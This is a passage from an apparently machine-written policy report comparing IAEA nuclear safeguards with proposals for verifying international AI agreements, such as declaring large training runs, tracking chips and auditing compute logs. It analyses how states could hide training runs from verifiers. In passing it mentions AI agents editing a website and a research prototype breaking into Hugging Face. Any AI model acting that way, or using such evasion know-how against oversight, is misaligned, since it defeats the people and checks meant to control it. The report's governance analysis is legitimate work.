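| Pure compounds of plutonium | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Pure compounds of highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match conversion time, though the agency may accept longer times in a state where it has found no undeclared material. Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium much more often than fuel for an ordinary power reactor. For each state, planners can also set a target probability of detecting the loss of one significant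 quantity within a given period. Checking compliance then means asking whether 8 kg of plutonium could have disappeared since the last visit without anyone noticing.

For example, the agency estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is the basis of the estimate in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the stock would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further.

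Inspectors also do not need to find out what a state did with missing material, because the standard agreement defines diversion to include removal "for purposes unknown", according to an older IAEA article. A state that cannot account for 8 kg of plutonium has a serious problem even if nobody finds a bomb. Under California's AI incident law, by contrast, officials may have to decide whether a model was being deceptive.

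### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors' findings go to the Director General, who reports to the agency's Board of Governors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members. The Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance, which is partly a political decision because its members represent governments.

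The agency's Statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. ABP Live's *IAEA, Iran and the Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board still has considerable freedom to decide when a violation is serious enough to report and, evidently, how long to wait before reporting it. Findings of non-compliance are rare. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

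The agency can itself penalise a state by withholding technical assistance, asking it to return equipment the agency supplied, and suspending its membership privileges. These penalties would do little to deter a government with its own scientists and uranium. Stronger measures belong to the Security Council, which the Statute of the IAEA recognises as having the main responsibility for international peace and security. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but this takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises.

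A good argument for separating verification from enforcement is that inspectors who do not choose the punishment have less reason to adjust their findings to suit it, and a government may admit them more readily. But a well-supported finding can go without a response for years if the permanent members of the UN Security Council disagree.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was an NPT member, and inspectors had found its declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave them much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq's declarations, though roughly correct, had been far from complete. Some of the secret work had taken place close to buildings that the inspectors regularly inspected.

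The agency's members now concluded that existing agreements already entitled it to look for undeclared material, although many people had assumed that it could check only what a state declared. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme. It could introduce some measures under its existing authority, but others needed new consent from each state. The measures that needed consent became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq. States can still refuse to join the protocol, but those that accept it provide information about uranium mines and some nuclear waste, among other things, and give inspectors access to more places. In 1999 the agency could conclude for the first time that all nuclear material in a particular country remained in peaceful use.

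North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples suggested it had done so several times. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it had left the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

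*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites North Korea as evidence that safeguards detect violations and trigger an international response. Detection worked impressively, since a few samples exposed North Korea's false account of its past work. The response is a less persuasive model, because UN sanctions came 13 years after the finding, when the country already had a bomb. North Korea was still on the Board's agenda in September 2026, when the EU (2026) thanked the agency for its latest report on the country.

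### Iran since June 2025

Iran's case began with uranium traces at sites it had never declared. After years of investigation, Grossi reported on 31 May 2025 that three sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* judged that the report gave clear evidence of violations but none of a current weapons programme. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully with the investigation. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material.

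Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities continued until 24 June and that the United States attacked three facilities on 22 June. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Grossi insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.

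UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 by a separate route. The 2015 nuclear deal had suspended six Security Council resolutions against Iran. If a participant declared that Iran had broken the deal, the resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, and Russia and China could not veto it because no vote was needed to restore the resolutions. The World Trade Organization's rule on retaliation works on a similar principle. The restored resolutions require Iran to stop enriching uranium, separating plutonium and working on heavy water, which some reactors use. Russia and China dispute that the sanctions validly returned.

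On 9 September 2025 in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for restarting inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board demanded detailed reports on its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its verification work for a second time. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports Grossi's view that a later memorandum between Washington and Tehran required access for inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal.

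On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board had put off the report when it made its finding and at four later meetings, to give Iran time to cooperate. The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that many saw the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. In 2006, when relations among the great powers were different, both countries had voted to report Iran under the same procedure, and the Council imposed sanctions before the end of that year.

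Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other Iranian facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the agency calling safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". That may be true of some of those sites, but danger from damaged buildings cannot explain why inspectors are also shut out of most of the 13 declared facilities that the agency lists as unaffected by the 2025 attacks.

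Iran has also made a political argument. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but Iran evidently wants more than that. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

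The agency has thus lost two of its three streams of evidence on Iran's uranium and relies mainly on outside information. In early 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to check the contents. The agency also does not know the exact location of one new enrichment plant, because it had to cancel its first visit, planned for June 2025. Under the detection goals, compounds of highly enriched uranium need checking within weeks, but inspectors have been unable to check Iran's for more than 17 months.

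*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes the finding as the apparent start of an escalation that culminated in the air strikes, after which Iran accused Grossi of bias. The timing does not prove that the finding caused the attacks, but it gives other governments a reason to fear that admitting inspectors could help an enemy justify a war. An AI inspectorate would have to overcome the same fear.

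### Krawec's 24 tools

In a 2026 study, Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an equivalent of each in AI model development and compute. She graded the feasibility of each equivalent on how technically complex it would be, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would be willing and able to use it, and whether it could start within about a year. She discussed three at length, and took no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

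| Nuclear tool | Use in safeguards | AI version | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects public material about nuclear programmes | A public database of model releases, research, leaks, patents and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets states report more than they must, or more often | Developers publish extra details on incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
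| Physical Inventory Listing | Itemises all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low |

The grades depend more on consent than on technology. Independent researchers could build the database without permission, while voluntary reporting depends on companies being willing to report. Krawec rated hardware lists low because no central body has the power to demand them, although they are not especially difficult to produce.

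The database would be a form of monitoring, and it could have helped in 2026. The edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German website were visible to anyone for months before the public heard of them. Analysts with a good collection system might have noticed them sooner, but only if they had thought to watch an obscure website. They would not have learned about the alert inside OpenAI on 27 June. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete.

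Krawec's medium grade for voluntary reporting seems a little generous. In the nuclear system, voluntary reports supplement compulsory ones. For example, a state with an Additional Protocol must make formal declarations once a year and may volunteer data every month. Most countries impose no comparable duty on AI developers, so voluntary reports would often be the main evidence, and companies could leave out anything embarrassing. Krawec suggests governments could encourage fuller reports by warning of legislation.

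She also recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party checks. This may be the most useful idea to borrow, because no single source is reliable enough. Even OpenAI's own logs of the Hugging Face attack contained some false entries.

### The case for and against an IAEA for AI

Accascina, a former UN development official who supports an international agency, argued in July 2026 that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no presence where companies build it. Britain and the United States test frontier models, while the other 191 UN members have no such assurance. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, countries without a nuclear industry benefit from checks they could never carry out themselves. Accascina also points out that an agreement between Washington and Moscow looked impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. As a first step, he proposes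 a UN evaluation unit that AI laboratories would invite to test their models. Such a unit could lose its access, as Britain did in September 2026.

The nuclear history is also less encouraging than he suggests. When the agency was founded in 1957, it lacked most of its present powers. Comprehensive safeguards came after the NPT, and the Additional Protocol came in 1997. The two rivals did not accept the same inspections as everyone else. The five recognised nuclear powers have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each lists eligible facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, so it would be asking the strongest powers to accept the kind of inspections they have mostly required of others.

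A deeper problem is that AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity. Better engineering does not change the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The closest equivalent for AI is a compute threshold, but compute measures the effort that goes into training, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that an inspector can measure nuclear material without being as capable as the people who run the plant, whereas testing an AI system's abilities may require an evaluator as capable as the system. The Hugging Face investigation gives this some support, since METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

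Nuclear-style accounting would not detect the copying of an AI model's weights, because the original stays in place and nothing is missing from the inventory, whereas a plant that loses 8 kg of plutonium has 8 kg less. Inspectors could keep accounts of chips, which are physical objects, but not of the models that run on them.

AI also has far more legitimate uses than plutonium. A model that repairs hospital software may be equally good at finding flaws for an attacker, so an agency could not treat possession of a powerful model as suspicious in itself. It would have to judge what the model can do and how its developer controls it, and those judgments are much easier to dispute than the weight of a plutonium stockpile.

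The objection that private companies build AI is weaker, because private companies also own nuclear plants. The IAEA deals with their governments, which must keep national accounts of nuclear material. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify states and let them supervise firms follows the same pattern. Commercial secrecy is also not a decisive obstacle, since the IAEA already keeps states' declarations confidential.

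Some supporters of a nuclear-style agency for AI expect it to enforce the rules, which the IAEA does not do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos (2023) of seven proposed models for international AI institutions, in which the IAEA recurs as an example of a body that enforces standards or restrictions. But export controls, which can deny a state nuclear supplies, are the responsibility of governments and arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, of which the IAEA is not a member. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an AI agency would probably also depend on consent and lack enforcement powers of its own.

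Some of the agency's rules, such as its rule on early notice, could transfer to AI without the rest of the institution. States once had to send design information for a new plant no later than about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. They must now send it as soon as they decide to build. A similar rule for AI would require developers to report a frontier model when they decide to train it, and would have covered the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. Iran stopped applying the nuclear rule in February 2021. It has since announced plans for new reactors, and the agency has received no early design information for any of them.

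## A US-China agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published on the national security website War on the Rocks, sketches a hypothetical US-China agreement whose main idea is also early notice. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. An undeclared run of that size would break the agreement. Neither country would have to limit its models, so each would gain only a warning that the other was about to start a large training run. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers this weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful.

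The agreement appeals to both countries only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that did would lose part of its advantage by declaring its training runs. That condition may not hold in Washington. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology and also to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But a longer lead would leave the United States with less to gain from exchanging declarations.

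In Daley's sketch, national law would make AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters keep records that they could not secretly alter. A secretariat run by both governments would receive narrow extracts, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for access to a site when the evidence was inconsistent. Like nuclear inspectors, it would have to establish that the declarations were correct and complete. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart organise verification around three goals: tracking compute, ruling out large training runs on known compute, and certifying that the results of model evaluations are authentic.

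### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and as distributed training improves, many small data centres will be able to share one run. Advanced chips are easier to track because they come from few companies through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras to confirm that none leave.

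Chips could also report their own location. Each would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and the scheme would fail if an attacker extracted that key and used it elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of the work notes that today's chips were not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker.

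How many missing chips should worry an inspector depends on how quickly they could finish a large run:

days = compute limit ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × 86,400)

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which the Biden administration wanted American companies to report training runs, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the theoretical peak of a leading chip from 2023. Then 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips in about 290 days. If the two governments wanted to detect a violation within 90 days, a shortfall of about 32,000 chips would be serious, because that many could reach the limit in that time. A compute limit therefore gives inspectors something like the IAEA's significant quantity, at least for hardware.

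This quantity changes with every generation of chips. If chips ran three times as fast, 100,000 of them would need less than ten days and the 90-day quantity would fall to about 11,000. The inventory would therefore have to record the type of each chip as well as the number of chips. The formula gives the fastest case, because real runs lose time to faults and runs spread over distant sites lose some efficiency. The agreement would also need to define an operation, including its numerical precision, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers.

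The parties would have to decide which chips count. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, 2025) that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. MIRI thinks most such chips do not yet need monitoring, but expects governments to adjust the boundary as algorithms improve. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres outside China, so a list of chips on Chinese soil would miss some of their training runs. The duty to declare would therefore have to apply to a country's companies wherever they train, and the governments that host the data centres would have to cooperate.

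### Accounting for how chips are used

Counting a country's chips can establish what it could train, but not what it has trained. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check actual use, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and under the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million of them.

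The table shows how this argument gets harder to make as a country acquires more chips. The last column gives how many randomly chosen pieces of logged work a verifier must check for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece, if a cheat has hidden one 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year's records.

| Chips covered | Share of a year's chip-hours that one run needs | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
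| 10,000 | 79% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 7.9% | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.79% | 377 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.16% | about 1,890 |

A verifier can rule out a violation at a site with 10,000 chips by confirming a little over a fifth of its chip-hours. For a national stock of 5 million chips, the verifier would have to confirm more than 99.8 percent. A higher declaration threshold would make verification easier, because bigger runs are harder to hide, but fewer models would be declared.

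The numbers in the last column come from basic probability. If 1 percent of the logged work is false, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing it, so 300 checks find at least one false piece with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. For each check, the verifier could rerun a short piece of the work. For example, the developer could save a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, and the verifier could repeat the training from one copy to see whether it produces the next. If each piece took 1,000 chip-hours, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could complete 300 checks in about twelve days.

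The calculation assumes that the verifier picks the pieces at random once the data centre can no longer change its records, and that the pieces are of similar size. If one of 1,000 logged jobs of very different sizes contained the whole violation, 300 random checks would find it only 30 percent of the time. Inspectors should therefore sample blocks of chip-hours instead of jobs.

A check may also miss false work. If each check caught it only half the time, the chance of finding any would fall from 95 to about 78 percent. Honest work can also fail a check, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. If honest work failed one check in a hundred, an honest country would face at least one false accusation in 95 percent of inspections. The checks also cover only the chips in the log.

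Verifiers could also use power meters and other physical measurements. Training and ordinary use produce different power patterns, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these patterns would reliably expose a state trying to disguise its work. They think it would help if verifiers could briefly examine the code and match known programs to their power patterns.

### Six layers of verification

No single method covers both declared and undeclared work well, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) proposes six layers of verification. It argues that each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat with confidence.

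| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its own work for confidential analysis | States may distrust chips from a rival's suppliers | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Research |
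| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of it | Needs new sensors, secure enclosures and trusted clusters | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully | Could start soon |
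| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's AI projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Existing practice |

The layers are less independent than they look, because the three that rely on people could fail together in a country where employees fear the state. Suppose 500 people knew about a secret run and each had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others did. The probability of at least one report would be about 92 percent. With 50 people, it would be about 22 percent. Fear affects everyone at once, so the real chances would be lower, and a laboratory that automates more of its research needs fewer people who know. The paper discusses how to protect whistleblowers from their own government, but that protection is the hardest part of the whistleblowing layer to test before a crisis.

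Monitoring features built into chips are hard to trust because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Each country would have to trust features designed by the other's companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. A separate monitoring device is easier to agree on because it doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing. The two countries could build it together in an older type of factory and inspect the result.

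Undeclared sites remain the hardest to verify, because inspectors have no logs to sample. Satellite images and records of electricity use can show large facilities, and Harack and colleagues expect states' own intelligence to reveal a rival's investment in chips and power in broad terms, but not the details of its computing. A mismatch in the chip accounts would probably be better evidence. If factories delivered a million chips and inspectors could find only 950,000, the missing 50,000 would deserve attention even if satellites had found no undeclared site. Chips sold before the agreement would make these accounts uncertain at first.

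### What could start now

Inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately if governments let them in. MIRI suggests modelling the inspections on those under START, the nuclear arms reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow. Some leading chips already include confidential computing, which lets a chip process data without showing it to the machine's owner. Most other technical methods need research. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of powerful AI, so it has a reason to emphasise that verification is possible, but its account of what is ready is fairly cautious.

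Harack and colleagues assessed the prospects for verification under four pessimistic assumptions: training across many sites would be almost as efficient as training at one, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work. They still concluded that rules about computing in data centres, which no one can verify today, could be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons even then.

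They are more optimistic than others about the time needed, and think monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart expected one type of device to need up to two years of design and testing before anyone could fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems, including how to make enclosures that resist tampering and how to confirm from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work. A prototype in a few months seems possible, but a device that each government trusts to withstand the other's best engineers will probably take much longer.

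### When the model changes after training

The duty to declare depends on the compute used in one stage of a model's development, and later stages can change what the model can do. Better algorithms also weaken the limit, even if every developer complies. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then two years after the agreement was signed a developer would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach an ability that had required 10²⁶ FLOP. That run would be far below the limit and would not have to be declared.

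Fine-tuning creates a similar gap. If the company behind Tern trains the model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, neither run reaches the limit, but together they exceed it. Heavy use at run time is harder to deal with because there would be no training run to declare. Many recent models work through a problem in long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Daley notes that giving a model more compute for this can produce new abilities without any new training.

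The proposed repairs vary in how much they would help:

- **Revising the limit.** The two governments could lower the limit regularly as algorithms improve, which seems the most necessary repair. But at 10²⁵ FLOP a run would be ten times as easy to hide, so the number of checks would rise roughly tenfold, and more ordinary commercial work would need declaring. Companies also keep their best evidence about algorithms secret.
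- **Counting all training together.** The agreement could add up every round of training on a model and its descendants. This would fix the Tern example cheaply, but nobody could keep the total once the weights were public and strangers were fine-tuning copies.
- **Limiting connections between chips.** Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow link can carry a model's answers but not the data needed for distributed training. On the earlier assumptions, one such group would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Data centres that accepted the restriction could be exempt from most accounting, but the restriction would not reduce heavy use at run time.
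- **Monitoring use.** Developers could keep weights inside a few secure data centres, where verifiers would watch how the model runs. This would cover every copy of a model that stays there, but not one that its developer has already published.
- **Testing the model.** Joint evaluations would measure abilities directly instead of inferring them from compute. Verifiers would need to know that the tested model was the one in use, and Scher and Thiergart suggest running both inside the same kind of protected area on a chip. MIRI warns that AI is still developing faster than evaluators' ability to test it.

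These weaknesses would do more harm to a ban on large training runs than to a duty to declare them. If the limit is outdated, a ban allows the models it was meant to prevent, but a duty to declare still gives notice of the largest projects. For this reason, Daley treats training compute as a warning indicator rather than a measure of what a model can do.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides considered on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the Americans wanted seven. Daley emphasises that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept and how much spying it would risk. The two sides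 also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Chayes and Chayes noted that it is easy to obey, partly because it omits the tests that would have required inspections.

Daley relates the episode to work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms-control agreements are rare because access that shows whether a state complies may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share the same buildings. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large and easy to identify, with biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Large AI data centres fall in between, because they are visible from outside but the same chips may serve an online shop and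 an intelligence agency on the same day.

An inspector who checks whether a run stayed below the limit could learn how quickly a country can bring chips together, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even brief summaries, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. States also have to worry about what future AI systems could infer from data handed over today.

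Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying provides less data, so the other side has more doubts and demands more access, which increases the fear. Better analysis does not necessarily break this cycle, because the software that detects a hidden run also extracts more secrets from ordinary records.

His reply is to filter the monitoring. Inspectors would receive an answer to the question of compliance and as little else as possible, and the inspected country would be able to check what they had collected, kept and passed on. The Oxford report describes how this could work:

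1. During training, equipment in the data centre computes short codes from the program, the data and the weights, and gives them to the other side. The codes reveal none of the contents.
2. Later, the developer sends encrypted copies of selected files to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, repeat part of the work and run the other side's tests.
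4. Only the results leave the building, so the inspecting side does not see the files and the developer does not see the tests.

The scheme would also ease the dispute about the number of inspections. In 1963 every additional inspection meant more foreign officials at sensitive sites. A filtered check reveals very little, so it should be easier to accept an increase from 300 checks to 459, which would raise the chance of detecting false work from 95 to 99 percent if 1 percent of the work were false. But nobody has built a neutral data centre for this, and Daley calls it conjecture that filtering would hold up against a determined state. Recent tests of methods that reveal very little covered only six narrow tasks. Filtering also does nothing about a country's own spies.

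Joint testing cannot remove politics from verification. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but the opponents relied on the assumptions that made it look easiest. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with distributed training. Daley suggests that both countries agree in advance on which forms of cheating to test and how, and publish the range of uncertainty without explaining the methods. Joint testing has a precedent. An international group of experts spent two decades working on monitoring techniques that governments later included in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but AI would require a much faster schedule.

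The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control, calling it a "category error" to treat AI like weapons that inspectors can count and cap (NIPP (2026)). It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real contest is over industrial inputs such as chips, energy and talent. This is a reasonable objection to limits on what AI can do, but it is less convincing against a duty to declare training runs, which would cap nothing and would count one of those inputs. It does help explain why states would resist such a duty, because reporting large runs would reveal the strength of each country's AI industry.

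### Judging and answering a breach

The joint secretariat could report that 40,000 chips were unaccounted for, but the two governments would have to decide whether this broke the agreement. The IAEA's Board can outvote the country under investigation, whereas in a two-party agreement the accused government would have half the votes. International staff or a few respected outside experts could make findings harder to dismiss, and publishing the findings would let other countries judge them. Chinese experts would probably insist on a joint body in any case. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May that China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

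Timing matters at least as much. If 100,000 chips can complete the training run in 29 days, a month-long dispute over access could end after the developer has finished the model and copied it. Daley therefore wants reporting from chips during the run, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance. These could escalate from more intensive inspections to suspending access to each other's markets.

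Some violations would be accidental. A run planned at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would cross the limit if it needed 20 percent more training than expected. The agreement could require developers to declare runs at half the limit, or give them a day to report an overrun. Either provision would fit Chayes and Chayes's argument that violations are often unintentional and are better managed than punished.

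Neither government is likely to install chips that automatically stop undeclared runs if its rival could use the same mechanism to shut down its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that can both monitor and enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and China talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but have reported no agreement to declare training runs. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after their only previous one. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China's announcement did not specify the subjects or participants.

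Negotiators took up AI again during trade talks in New York on 20 September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the summit as having no major breakthroughs, although it sped up work on military crisis communications.

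Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue would also involve sharing good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The main result he reported from that meeting, on 19 November, was the narrower understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The Chinese state news agency reported more generally that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

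Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and later spoke of "moderate regulations" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Neither side has explained how the understanding on military decisions would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It would be very hard to verify, because the records look much the same whether a human approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds or considers it carefully. Harack and colleagues rated rules on AI in weapons among the least verifiable they studied. The leaders made no commitment on data centres, where verification could become practical within a few years.

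Experts from both countries had proposed something more precise shortly before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published their recommendations together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) summarises the proposals. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also asks for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition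 of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same words for different degrees of automation.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, which contain useful definitions and rules but, as reported, no register of compute or inspections of data centres. The hotline would work as monitoring only if each side chose to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, and that officials in Beijing may need days to agree on a response. That could be too slow, since automated systems might exchange cyberattacks within minutes.

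Many Chinese specialists share the experts' caution. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic and recommended narrow steps, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and joint exercises based on possible incidents. These exchanges and exercises could also serve as the joint testing Daley wants before negotiations begin. American and Chinese engineers could add a few false entries to the log of an ordinary training run on a small cluster and see how many each verification method finds, without either country opening a sensitive data centre.

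Military contacts have continued at a lower level. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and the two armed forces are working slowly on a memorandum to prevent accidents. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in early December that Trump and Xi would meet within days for the fourth time that year.

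## The EU AI Office and the AI Act

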